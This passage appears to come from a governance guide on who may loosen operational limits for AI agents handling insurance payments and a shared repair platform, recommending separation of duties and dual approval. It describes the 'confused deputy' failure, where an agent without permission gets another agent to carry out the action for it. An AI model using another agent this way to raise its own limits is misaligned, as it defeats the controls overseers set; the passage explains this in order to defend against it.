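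The person who loosens a limit should not be someone who gains from faster payments, such as a manager with a target for claims closed per day. For a large or permanent change, the insurer could require approval from both the owner of the payment system and an employee responsible for risk. Agents should not be allowed to loosen their own limits, even indirectly. Reid and colleagues describe a failure called the confused deputy, in which an agent that lacks permission for an action asks another agent that has it, and the second agent complies. If a maintenance agent can edit the payment ceiling, it must verify that an authorised person approved the change, however reasonable the payment agent's request looks.

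A limit that protects several companies needs wider consent than one that protects a single company. If the repair platform protects a shared service by capping each company's requests, a higher cap could benefit one company while delaying the others. The participation agreement can let the platform operator lower the cap immediately in an emergency but require the members' approval to raise it.
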